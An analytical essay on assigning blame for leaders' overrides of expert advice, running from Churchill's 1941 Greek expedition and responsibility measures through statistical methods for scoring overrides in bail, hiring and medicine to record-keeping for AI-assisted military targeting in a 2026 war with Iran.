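The pathway runs through the first column. The planners in Cairo thought the expedition was unlikely to succeed, but Wavell disagreed. Eden and Dill relied on Wavell, and London relied on all three. If the failure is instead the allies' loss of the Aliakmon line, the pathway runs through the second column, and Papagos and Eden bear the most blame. This is Doughty's objection in practice. The best response is to draw both pathways and state which question each one answers.

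### What the commanders' consent changes

The records do not support the claim that Churchill overruled his generals, which is part of the popular charge that he sent an army to defeat in Greece for political reasons. The official history says that there was "no question of being pressed from London", since Churchill had shown that he would support his envoys if they backed out. Menzies (1941), the Australian prime minister, reported in a cable home from London, *Mr R. G. Menzies, Prime Minister, to Mr A. W. Fadden*, that the War Cabinet was unanimous and that Dill and Wavell, who recommended the expedition, were able and cautious.

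Stubbs argues that political pressure had worn the commanders down. In August 1940 Churchill summoned Wavell to England for "severe discussions" and considered replacing him. When Dill later reported that Wavell had no troops to spare for Greece, Churchill allegedly replied that they needed a court martial out there. Air Chief Marshal Sir Arthur Longmore had complained repeatedly that he was short of aircraft, but he said nothing about it at the February meeting with the Greeks. The written rebuke from Churchill that Stubbs quotes is dated 24 March, a month after that meeting, so it cannot explain Longmore's silence. Churchill's treatment of Wavell is better evidence for Stubbs's argument because it came before the meeting.

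Both accounts can be partly right. In his cable to Eden, Churchill gave the generals permission to refuse and also told them which answer he hoped for, and a commander who had nearly lost his job might have given more weight to that hope. But Dill could still say no. On 3 March he refused to commit British troops to the forward line that Papagos wanted, because he thought the plan unsound, though refusing a Greek general did not put Dill's job at risk.

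A third possibility is that Wavell only pretended to agree. Horner, in *Britain and the Campaigns in Greece and Crete in 1941*, reports the historian Robin Higham's speculation that Wavell meant to send his forces slowly, so that he could pull out the few that had arrived when the Germans attacked, which he expected in early March. Bad weather then delayed the attack by a month. *British Intervention in Greece 1940-1941: The anatomy of a grand deception* calls Wavell a realist and an expert at deception. As with General Franks and the plan for Iraq in 2003, the written record would look much the same whether the commander was persuaded, worn down or pretending. If Wavell was persuaded, he made a bad judgment in good faith. If he was worn down, Churchill and Eden share the blame for his advice. If he was pretending, he misled them, and their share is smaller.

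Leaders and commanders can also consent to a plan through a misunderstanding. Horner writes that Lieutenant General Sir Thomas Blamey, who commanded the Australian troops, disliked the plan but hesitated to complain because he believed Menzies had approved it. Menzies had doubts too, but he assumed Wavell had consulted Blamey. Each took the other's silence for agreement, and by the time Blamey cabled his misgivings to his government, the decision had been made.

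The evidence does support a different charge against Churchill, that he wanted the expedition, let his advisers know it, invited them to refuse and then accepted their agreement without checking it properly. He told Eden that "a precise military appreciation is indispensable", but the War Cabinet approved the expedition without waiting for Eden's final assessment, which crossed with the news of the decision. According to that assessment, Admiral Sir Andrew Cunningham could not promise to keep the Greek ports clear of mines, and Longmore was by no means confident that he could provide enough air support. Eden had already warned Churchill in February that his gravest anxiety was about the air.

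### The disputed costs

Critics often add that the expedition lost Britain North Africa. They argue that after capturing Benghazi in early February, Wavell's army could have gone on to Tripoli and driven out the last Italians before the Germans arrived in strength. According to the official history, the army would quite possibly have taken Tripoli because Italian morale was so low, but the navy would have struggled to supply the port, and defending it would have used up fighters and anti-aircraft guns that were already scarce.

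On 10 February the Defence Committee in London decided against an advance on Tripoli, and the commanders-in-chief agreed that the Balkans should come first. By 7 March German troops were already reaching Libya. Someone who blames the decision of 7 March can therefore count only the weakness of the force left in Libya, not the failure to take Tripoli. General Erwin Rommel drove that force back to the Egyptian border that spring, and Horner says the expedition left Wavell ill-prepared for the attack. Wavell did keep back an Australian division and a Polish brigade that he had meant to send to Greece, and nobody knows how much difference the troops he did send would have made in Libya.

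Some historians dispute that the expedition failed. Horner is most persuaded by Craig Stockings and Eleanor Hancock, who call it an essentially successful political gesture made with relatively minor losses. They quote Churchill saying that the force's only role was to give as much help as possible for as long as possible. But he said this on 18 April, when the campaign was already going badly, so it is weak evidence of what he had wanted in February. They also argue that the German campaign in Greece was the main reason Hitler invaded the Soviet Union as late as June, which other historians deny. Even if Stockings and Hancock are right, this does little to defend Churchill, because the expedition was not meant to delay that invasion.

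### A measure of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern offer a way to put numbers on responsibility. Take an act that helped to cause an outcome, and count the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. If this number is *k*, then

responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so each of those voters has a responsibility of 1.

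Suppose a prime minister, a chief of the general staff and a theatre commander all approve a plan that ends in disaster, and the army would have been safe without it. Their responsibility depends on what it would have taken to stop the plan.

| Rule for going ahead | Other refusals needed first (*k*) | Responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 0 | 1 |
| Any two must agree | 1 | 1/2 |
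| Any one is enough | 2 | 1/3 |

If each of the three officials could have stopped the plan, each is fully responsible and scores 1, so the scores add up to 3. Adding the generals to the list does not reduce the prime minister's score, because the scores are not shares of a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern note that, similarly, American injury law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility when another also caused the harm.

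The official history suggests that Churchill, Dill and Wavell could each have stopped the expedition to Greece, which gives each a responsibility of 1. If Eden would have pressed on after one of them objected, but not after two did, each has a responsibility of 1/2. The formula cannot determine which is true. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) treats this as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model best describes what happened.

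The measure leaves out what each official knew. Chockler and Halpern account for this with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given his beliefs before he acted. Suppose the prime minister thought the plan had a 20% chance of losing the army, while the theatre commander, who had read his planners' paper, put the chance at 70%. If each could have stopped the plan, their degrees of blame are 0.2 and 0.7. If the prime minister should have asked for that paper, an inquiry can use 0.7 for him as well.

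The score ignores differences in power too. A prime minister and a theatre commander who could each have stopped the plan both score 1, although the prime minister can dismiss the commander. Halpern calls the definition "admittedly a naive definition" and considers giving some people's decisions more weight. That would not change the scores here, because his weights apply to the other decisions that would have to change, and in this case none would. The score also counts the commander's approval as his own act even if the prime minister frightened him into it.

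The measure also does not consider motives or alternatives. Chockler and Halpern say that President Truman was clearly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly requires looking at what else he could have done. The same is true of a leader who accepts a 70% risk to an army because the alternative is to lose an ally.

### The right to be wrong

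An inquiry also has to decide whether the leader was entitled to overrule the officers. The political scientist Peter Feaver, who set out his theory of civilian control in *Armed Servants* (2003), argues that elected leaders have "a right to be wrong". Officers may know more about the danger, but only elected leaders can decide how much danger the country should accept, and for what. If officers could block every decision they thought mistaken, they would be governing. Voters are supposed to punish a leader who uses this right badly.

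This argument is about who has the right to decide, so it does not excuse a bad decision. A leader can have every right to overrule the staff and still deserve blame for doing it without reading their paper. But the argument protects officers from blame for carrying out a lawful order they advised against, and it means that overruling experts is not a fault in itself.

Cohen goes further in *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion. He argues that good war leaders question their generals closely, look into details and sometimes intervene, because military advice is often divided and may rest on unexamined assumptions. He calls this an unequal dialogue, in which both sides speak bluntly but the leader has the last word. By this standard Churchill intervened too little over Greece, and should have asked for the Cairo planners' views and asked Longmore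 directly whether he could protect the army.

Others want leaders to defer more to their commanders. Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) held that politicians should set a war's aims and let professional officers run it. Michael Desch, in *Bush and the Generals* (2007), blamed much of the trouble in Iraq on civilian interference in military planning, and wanted civilians to give the armed forces more latitude in tactical and operational matters.

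Greece is a difficult case for those who favour deference, because the War Cabinet deferred to its commanders and the campaign was still lost. They can answer that Wavell's advice was no longer purely professional by then, and that the politicians should have listened to the planners. But to do that, politicians have to look beyond the senior general's advice, which is the kind of probing Cohen recommends. Deference also works better when the question is mainly military, such as whether 20 battalions can hold a mountain line. It was the War Cabinet's job to decide whether keeping faith with an ally was worth risking an army.

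### The duty to object

If leaders make the final decision, officers have to make sure those leaders hear their objections first. H. R. McMaster argued in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that during the escalation in Vietnam, the Joint Chiefs of Staff failed to tell President Lyndon Johnson plainly what they thought the war would require. Unlike a leader who overrides advice he has heard, a leader whose advisers keep quiet may not know that they disagree with him.

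An adviser meets this duty by making a clear, specific objection before the decision to someone who can act on it. Longmore met only part of it. He told Eden on 21 February he was worried about the German air force, and Eden passed this on. But Stubbs thinks the Greeks might have refused British help if Longmore had spoken up the next day. Blamey objected clearly but too late. The Cairo planners objected in time, but Wavell chose not to adopt their view, so he is to blame for that.

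People disagree about what an officer should do when the leader hears his objection and goes ahead anyway. The usual view is that he should carry out the order if it is lawful. Andrew Milburn, an officer in the US Marine Corps, argued in *Breaking Ranks* (2010) that officers must sometimes refuse even a legal order if it would do serious harm. But officers would then be deciding which harms the country may risk, and they could veto a leader's decision by threatening to resign together. An inquiry should not normally blame an officer for staying in his post after he has objected clearly. It can blame him if he later claims to have objected and no record supports him.

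### Who sits on the inquiry

Knowing the outcome biases all members of an inquiry, but their backgrounds and instructions also affect whom they blame. After the defeat in France in 1940, the British Army set up the Bartholomew Committee, made up of five army officers. According to Stubbs, it heard more than forty army officers and one from the Royal Air Force. It decided that a major reason for the defeat was the air force's failure to play a supporting role to the army, as the committee believed the German air force did.

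After Greece, many soldiers again blamed the air force. This time a report by all the services concluded that putting the aircraft under army command would probably have made little difference, because there were too few of them. The two campaigns were different, so this doesn't prove that involving all the services changed the verdict. The Bartholomew findings on air support are still best read as the army's side of the argument. Stubbs was an RAF officer writing in the RAF's journal, although he blames Longmore as well as the army. Horner reports that Stockings and Hancock think German aircraft often had little effect on the retreat.

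An inquiry's mandate matters as much as its membership. Israel set up the Agranat Commission after Egypt and Syria surprised it in October 1973. Its five members were two Supreme Court judges, the state comptroller and two former chiefs of the general staff, and its mandate covered the days before the war and the first days of fighting. It recommended removing the chief of staff and the head of military intelligence. It cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, of personal responsibility, but it left the ministers' political responsibility to parliament and the voters, so its report did not acquit them politically. Many Israelis thought the generals had been blamed for the politicians' mistakes, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, resigned within weeks.

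Secrecy can limit an inquiry in the same way. Britain was reading German signals before the loss of Crete in May 1941, and Horner notes that the need to protect this source hampered the wartime investigations. Investigators could not fairly judge the commander's preparations if they could not discuss what he had been told about the coming attack.

An inquiry into an override should therefore include people from the armed service involved, people who have worked for political leaders, and people with neither background. Its mandate should let it examine the leader as well as the officers, and its report should list the witnesses it heard and the papers it could not see.

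## Scoring many overrides: what courts, hospitals and employers have learned

An inquiry into one override can take months. A defence ministry that wants to know whether its leaders override well in general has to judge dozens, and it can't convene a panel and run a wargame for each one. Courts, hospitals and employers face the same problem, because judges, doctors and managers often override a risk score, a treatment guideline or a job test. Researchers who have tried to score those overrides have worked out why counting the ones that ended badly is misleading, and what better scoring requires.

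### Outcomes that nobody sees

In many American courts a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until the trial. An algorithm often gives the judge a risk score based on the defendant's age and criminal record, with a recommendation to release or detain. If the judge releases the defendant, the court finds out whether he turns up for his trial and stays out of trouble. If the judge detains him, nobody finds out what he would have done. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels: the data show outcomes only for the option someone chose. (A "label" is the recorded outcome of a case.)

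Because of selective labels, failures are easier to see for some overrides than for others. A judge who detains someone the algorithm would have released won't see that person miss a court date, while a judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice is blamed for any robbery that follows. A simple count of failures therefore makes cautious judges look better than they are. A leader who calls off an offensive that his staff recommended benefits in a similar way, because nobody sees the victory he may have given up.

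### Forty overrides and four bad outcomes

Suppose a leader overrode his staff 40 times and four of those decisions ended badly. That 10% failure rate is almost no help in judging whether he should have listened. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if he overrides his staff and one if he follows their advice. Either can be good or bad, so there are four types of case. In *Triage Score*, a paper on bail decisions, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) give the types names that also fit overrides.

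| Type of case | If the leader overrides | If he follows the advice | What the override did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Ends well | Ends well | Nothing |
| Preventable | Ends well | Ends badly | Prevented a bad outcome |
| Backlash | Ends badly | Ends well | Caused a bad outcome |
| Hopeless | Ends badly | Ends badly | Nothing |

Each of the four failures was either backlash or a hopeless case, so the overrides caused between zero and four bad outcomes. Each of the other 36 decisions was either safe or preventable, so the overrides prevented between zero and 36. If the leader had always followed the advice, anywhere from none to all 40 of the decisions could have ended badly.

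Good evidence about the rejected plans would narrow this, but it would not show which overrides caused or prevented a bad outcome. Suppose experts establish that ten of the 40 cases would have ended badly if the leader had followed the advice, compared with the four that did. His overrides then prevented six more bad outcomes than they caused, but they might have prevented six and caused none, or prevented ten and caused all four. The difference of six is enough to decide whether he should go on overriding, but finding out whether he caused a particular disaster still requires examining that case.

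Comparing a leader's overrides with the advice he followed doesn't solve the problem either, because leaders tend to override in hard cases. Suppose the staff made 160 recommendations, 60 of them in hard cases, and the leader overrode half of the hard ones and a tenth of the easy ones.

| Cases | Overridden | Of these, ended badly | Followed | Of these, ended badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (60) | 30 | 4 (13%) | 30 | 8 (27%) |
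| Easy (100) | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| All (160) | 40 | 4 (10%) | 120 | 8 (7%) |

All the failures came in hard cases, and there his overrides failed half as often as the staff's advice. His overrides have the higher failure rate in the bottom row only because most of them were in hard cases, while most of the advice he followed was in easy ones.

### Showing the advice in randomly chosen cases

A court can randomize whether a judge sees an algorithm's advice, though nobody would randomize whether the judge overrides it. Imai and colleagues report such a trial in four Utah counties. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. For each defendant, chance determined whether the judge received it. Random assignment spreads the hard cases roughly evenly between the two groups, so a large difference between them can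 be attributed to the advice.

The judges were much harsher than the algorithm. Without its advice, they demanded cash bail from defendants it would have released without any in 52.7% of all cases. With the advice, this fell to 46.1%. Some of the drop may have come from self-protection, since a judge who follows a recommendation can cite it if the case goes wrong. In another study of bail, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and suggests that they reduced the consequences judges faced for mistakes.

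The trial measures the effect of showing judges the advice, not the effect of overriding it. Judges who saw a recommendation still chose when to reject it, and probably did so in unusual cases. In the group where judges did not see the advice, they released some of the defendants the algorithm would have released and required cash bail from others. Of those released, 9.8% were rearrested, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. Cash bail may have done harm, or the judges may have demanded it from people who worried them.

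To separate these explanations, Imai and colleagues must also assume that, once they account for everything the judge knew, the judge's choice is unrelated to how the defendant would have behaved. This is plausible in Utah, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing and the researchers obtained the same files, including the arresting officer's sworn statement. It would be much less plausible for a leader who had just spoken privately to an ally.

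Even then, the trial does not settle who decided better, because that depends on how one values the outcomes. Judges who saw the advice were more lenient, so they did better if cash bail does great harm to defendants and the public. The answer also depends on whether demanding bail from someone who would have behaved anyway counts as a harm. A ministry would face the same question about an override that neither led to a disaster nor prevented one.

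### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Where nobody has run an experiment, comparing strict and lenient decision-makers can partly replace one. A strict judge detains many defendants whom a lenient judge would release, so the lenient judge's record helps show how those defendants would have behaved if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses this method in a large mid-Atlantic American city, where cases were assigned to judges more or less at random.

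In a made-up example, three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants with low risk scores, and 10%, 11% and 12% of those released, respectively, miss a court date or commit another offence. Since the judges see similar defendants, the trend suggests that the figure would be about 13% if a judge released them all. Angelova and colleagues made estimates of this sort at many cut-off scores, then used them to work out roughly how much misconduct there would be if the algorithm released any given share of defendants.

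They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. This separates two reasons for overriding that a count of overrides would not distinguish. A judge who overrides only because she wants to detain more people will do as well as an algorithm set to detain that many. If she does worse at the same release rate, she is worse at predicting who will misbehave. Likewise, an evaluator can check a leader's forecast against events, but not his willingness to take risks.

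On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They were similar to the others in overall leniency, political affiliation and years of experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which were in the algorithm's data. The other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

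The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. After hearing a case in which someone was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they were more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable drop in misconduct. A leader who has just lost an army might react similarly when next advised to hold.

The method assumes that cases reach judges by chance, that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge, and that misconduct is the right thing to measure. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they changed how they extended the trend and how they defined misconduct. The third assumption is easier to defend for bail than for war, because the law tells bail judges what to consider.

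*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a similar pattern at companies that tested job applicants but let managers ignore the results. Managers who overrode the test more often ended up with worse hires. Firms sometimes later hired applicants whom a manager had first passed over, so the study could observe the rejected option, which is rarely possible. These people tended to stay longer than the lower-scoring applicants the manager had preferred. That is good evidence that many of the overrides were mistakes, although length of stay is only one measure of a good hire.

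The evidence from medicine is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification, and another in which doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medicines less often than other patients did. The second result may mean that experts know when a guideline doesn't fit. The bail study doesn't show that people should never override.

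### Weighting by the probability of the choice

A third approach uses only the records of past decisions and corrects for the leader overriding more often in some kinds of case than in others. It weights each case by 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the leader's choice in a case of that kind, so less likely choices count for more.

In the 160 recommendations above, the leader overrode half of the hard ones, so each hard override stands for two hard cases. He overrode one in ten of the easy ones, so each easy override stands for ten. The four failures were all in hard cases, and the estimated number of failures if he had always overridden is

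4 × 2 = 8 out of 160, or 5%

The eight failures among the recommendations he followed were also in hard cases, so the estimate if he had always followed the advice is

8 × 2 = 16 out of 160, or 10%

The raw rates were 10% for overriding and 7% for following, so the weighting reverses the ranking.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, set out the two conditions that such an estimate needs. First, the records must contain everything that affected both the choice and the outcome, as Imai and colleagues assumed of the judges' files. If some "hard" cases were hopeless, and the leader could tell which but the records don't show it, the weights will be wrong. The second condition, overlap, is that each option must sometimes have been chosen in similar cases, so that the two can be compared.

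Overlap fails completely if the leader never overrides in easy cases. The probability of an override, *p*, is then zero, so the weight 1/*p* is undefined and there are no overrides to apply it to. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help. An evaluator can still draw a conclusion about hard cases, where the leader sometimes overrode and sometimes did not, but should not extend it to easy ones.

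The estimate is also unreliable when overlap barely holds. Suppose one of the four failed overrides had been in an easy case instead of a hard one. The estimated failure rate for always overriding would become 3 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 16 out of 160, or 10%, and the advantage of overriding would vanish. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) note in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that weights become unstable when an option is rarely chosen. They describe a common safeguard that combines the weights with a statistical model of the outcomes and gives the right answer if either is correct. If the leader never chose an option in some kind of case, though, the model can only extrapolate from other kinds.

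Athey and colleagues propose a different remedy for software that picks what to show people partly at random. The system records at least one item it could have shown but didn't, and how likely it was to choose that item relative to the one it showed. Each choice then becomes a small experiment, even if hidden factors influenced which items the system considered. Leaders don't choose at random, so an evaluator has to estimate the probabilities of their choices from their past behaviour.

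#### An AI's treatments for sepsis

The best-known argument about this method in medicine concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Komorowski and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician*, trained a program on intensive-care records to recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors had not followed the program, so the researchers used past records to estimate how patients would have done on its recommended doses. They concluded that its choices were on average better than the doctors'. They also found that deaths were lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the program's choices.

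Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, criticised this kind of evidence. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so a program that recommends small doses, or even one that never treats anyone, can look good simply because the patients who got little or no treatment were less ill.

Their other objection concerns overlap. Treating sepsis takes a series of decisions, and a patient's record is direct evidence for the program's strategy only if the doctors made the same choice each time. If there are ten decisions and the doctors agree with the program half the time on each, the share of patients who received its whole course of treatment is

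0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024

The records of 10,000 patients would then contain only about ten who show what the program's strategy does. A military campaign is also a series of decisions, so we may learn little from records of single battles about a strategy that no commander followed from start to finish. Past records can still suggest treatments worth testing, and the sepsis researchers could at least hope to test theirs in a proper trial.

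### Reporting only the limits

An evaluator who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can report the range of results consistent with the records. In the 160 cases, eight of the recommendations the leader followed ended badly. If he had also followed the other 40, between zero and 40 more would have ended badly, so the failure rate for always following the advice is between 5% and 30%. The same reasoning gives a range of 3% to 78% for always overriding it.

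The ranges for the two options overlap, as they always do when every case has one of two outcomes and the evaluator assumes nothing about the unseen ones. Such ranges can't show which option is better, but they do show how much of any firmer conclusion depends on assumptions. Some other questions can be answered without assumptions. Liu and colleagues show that an auditor can sometimes prove, whatever the missing outcomes would have been, that another algorithm would be more accurate for both of two groups of people and no less fair.

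An evaluator can add assumptions one at a time to see how each changes the range. Suppose the evaluator assumes that the staff's advice would have failed in at most half of the 40 cases where the leader rejected it. The range for always following the advice then narrows from 5–30% to 5–18%. A reader who thinks "half" is too generous to the staff can use a higher figure.

### Patients who might have woken

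The nearest parallel to a rejected military plan comes from intensive care. Patients often stay in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. If recovery looks very unlikely, doctors and relatives may agree to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether he would have woken. As with an override that ends in disaster, the stakes are too high for a randomized trial, and the result seems to confirm the forecast behind the decision. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* that this can become a self-fulfilling prophecy: doctors withdraw treatment because of a bad sign, then take the deaths as proof that the sign predicts death.

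Of the 2,391 comatose patients in their hospital's records, 1,431 had died after life support was withdrawn, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Doctors might also have held back some treatment from the patients who died of organ failure or another arrest. The recovery rate is 26% if none of the 1,431 would have recovered and 86% if all of them would have. Elmer and colleagues considered this range too wide to be useful, so they asked experts.

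Thirty-eight specialists from several countries reviewed the cases by video in groups of three or four. After discussing the scans and notes with a presenter, each separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. This took more than 1,000 hours of experts' time, or about 43 minutes per case.

In 36% of the cases, every expert put the patient's chance below 1%. In 16%, every expert put it at 1% or more, and in the remaining 48% they disagreed about whether it reached 1%. Still, in 86% of cases every expert put it below 10%. So the experts found few clear mistakes but many cases in which the decision rested on a forecast that other experts did not share.

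Elmer and colleagues checked the experts' consistency by showing them 34 cases again at least a year later, and the answers barely changed. To check accuracy, they included 30 patients who had recovered, with the outcome hidden, and the experts' typical estimate of these patients' chance of recovery was above 50%. This test may have been easy, because the files ran up to the day the patients left hospital. The test also doesn't show whether experts can tell a patient with a 1% chance from one with a 10% chance.

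The experts knew that the patients whose outcomes were uncertain had died, which may have lowered their estimates. An inquiry into an override should avoid this weakness in the design. Experts from the treating hospital also gave lower estimates than outsiders, perhaps because they knew its patients better or were inclined to agree with their colleagues.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used these estimates to test prediction models on a slightly different selection of patients from the same registry, 1,068 with known outcomes and 1,429 without. One model learned only from the known outcomes. Another also learned to match the experts' average estimate for the other patients.

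| | Learned from known outcomes only | Also learned from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes: chance of ranking a patient who recovered above one who didn't | 88% | 88% |
| Known outcomes: average squared error of the probabilities (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Unknown outcomes: average distance from the experts' estimate | 41 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The two models did equally well on the usual test of how well a model ranks patients, but they gave completely different answers for the majority of patients, whose outcomes nobody saw. Neither model is clearly better. The second agreed with the experts partly by giving almost everyone a low chance of recovery, including patients who did recover, and the experts may themselves be wrong. Similarly, a staff officer or an AI system might have an excellent record on the plans that leaders approved and still be badly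 wrong about the plans they rejected.

### What does not carry over to war

Leaders make far fewer large decisions than judges do. Imai and colleagues had 9,855 bail cases, while a wartime leader might override his staff on something important a few dozen times. To have an 80% chance of detecting that overriding cuts the failure rate from 20% to 10%, an evaluator would need about 200 overrides and 200 comparable cases in which the leader followed the advice. Adding other leaders and wars gives more cases but makes them less alike in ways that are easy to miss.

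All these methods also treat each case as separate. Imai and colleagues kept only each defendant's first arrest, partly to make the advice in one case less likely to affect another, and left the study of cases that affect each other's outcomes to future work. Decisions in war often depend on one another, like the leader's two refusals in the river case, and an override can use up the reserves that the next plan needs. Forty overrides in one campaign may therefore be much closer to one long case than to 40 separate ones, which would make the usual margins of error far too small.

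The more regular a commander's habits are, the less reliably his record predicts what will happen next, because an enemy, unlike a patient's illness, can study him. If he always refuses to retreat, the enemy can plan to surround his armies, which makes holding a position more dangerous. His past overrides may have worked only because the enemy did not yet expect them.

Commanders can't run random trials on their most important decisions, because nobody would withhold a warning from half of the leaders to compare the results. Comparing strict and lenient deciders is also difficult, because a country usually has one supreme leader at a time and wars aren't assigned to leaders at random. The comparison might work better for corps commanders in the same campaign, who face similar problems and receive similar advice. But army headquarters tends to send its best commanders to the worst places,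 which would make their overrides look worse than they were.

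## Scoring overrides of military AI recommendations

A headquarters that plans strikes with AI software can face a few dozen decisions in an hour, as many as the overrides a wartime leader might make in total. It therefore has enough cases to score, at least for single strikes, but it usually lacks a record of what the software recommended, who rejected the recommendation and why.

### Maven in the war with Iran

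The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American staffs planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one screen. Maven also uses Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that such tools sifted the data far faster than people could and flagged possible targets for commanders. General Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the American bombing of Iran in 2025, said his command had built a system that could strike over a thousand targets a day.

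Accounts differ on what Claude contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits it with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets and instead helps intelligence officers find points of interest. The difference affects scoring because turning down a target that the software proposed counts as overriding a recommendation, but reading a summary and then choosing a different building does not.

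Maven also generated courses of action, according to a Pentagon official cited in Arms Control Today's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. These were for single strikes and specified which unit should attack, from what direction and with which munitions. In *Modernizing Military Decision-Making* (2025), Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse describe how US European Command, where they served, was using Maven for larger decisions. They write that a strike might have a handful of preconditions, but committing a reserve or landing an army on a hostile coast can have hundreds that depend on one another.

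The US Air Force has published some of the few tests of AI-written courses of action, from a series of air-battle experiments called DASH. In September 2025 a general who worked on the programme said that the software had written ten plans in about eight seconds, while people needed about 16 minutes to write three, but that not all of the software's plans were viable. After a later round, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human teams' plans. In both rounds the plans were judged on paper and not flown against an enemy, so the tests show that software can write plans that experts accept, but not whether those plans would have won.

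### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which shows that a wall separating the two was built sometime between 2013 and 2016.

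Early reports blamed people and old databases. According to Just Security, a preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials who thought the compound had probably come from a target list that Central Command, which ran the campaign, had built over decades. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the change at the site in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that had no link to the official target database, and that the images used for the strike were seven years old.

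Later reporting attributed a larger role to AI. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries Bloomberg's report that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven to select targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon has not released the investigators' report, so outsiders cannot check how the investigators reached their conclusion or how much weight they gave each cause.

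These accounts are compatible. An old database entry could have made the school a target, and busy officers could have trusted what they saw on the screen. If the target came from the old list, the strike might have happened even without Maven, although a slower process might have left more time for somebody to look up the building. Albergotti notes that even Iranian business listings included the school.

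A test by the evaluation company Vals cannot answer that question, although people may cite it as if it did. Vals gave several AI models public satellite images of the site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (International Business Times UK) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model. Vals did not show that any of the models played a part in the strike. Opus 5.5 could not have, because Anthropic launched it in September, after the strike (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). The test is still useful evidence that a current model often misreads this kind of image.

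If Maven did recommend the school as a target, the officers accepted the recommendation. Rejecting it would have been the right override, but the problem of selective labels arises again here, because nobody would then have bombed the school and no newspaper would have mentioned it.

### The missing record of overrides

The Pentagon does not appear to have published how often officers rejected Maven's suggestions, or what happened afterwards. In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to strikes on civilians. She wanted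 the Pentagon to state in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI was involved. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called for reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly.

All of this concerns recommendations that people approved, and the record-keeping rules Congress is working on could also miss overrides. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would require a weapon system to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions for review after an engagement. When an officer rejects a target, there is no engagement to review. The clause also doesn't require operators to give their reasons, and it covers weapons, whereas Maven mostly provides advice to people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is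 Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that lawmakers now want rules for decision-support software as well.

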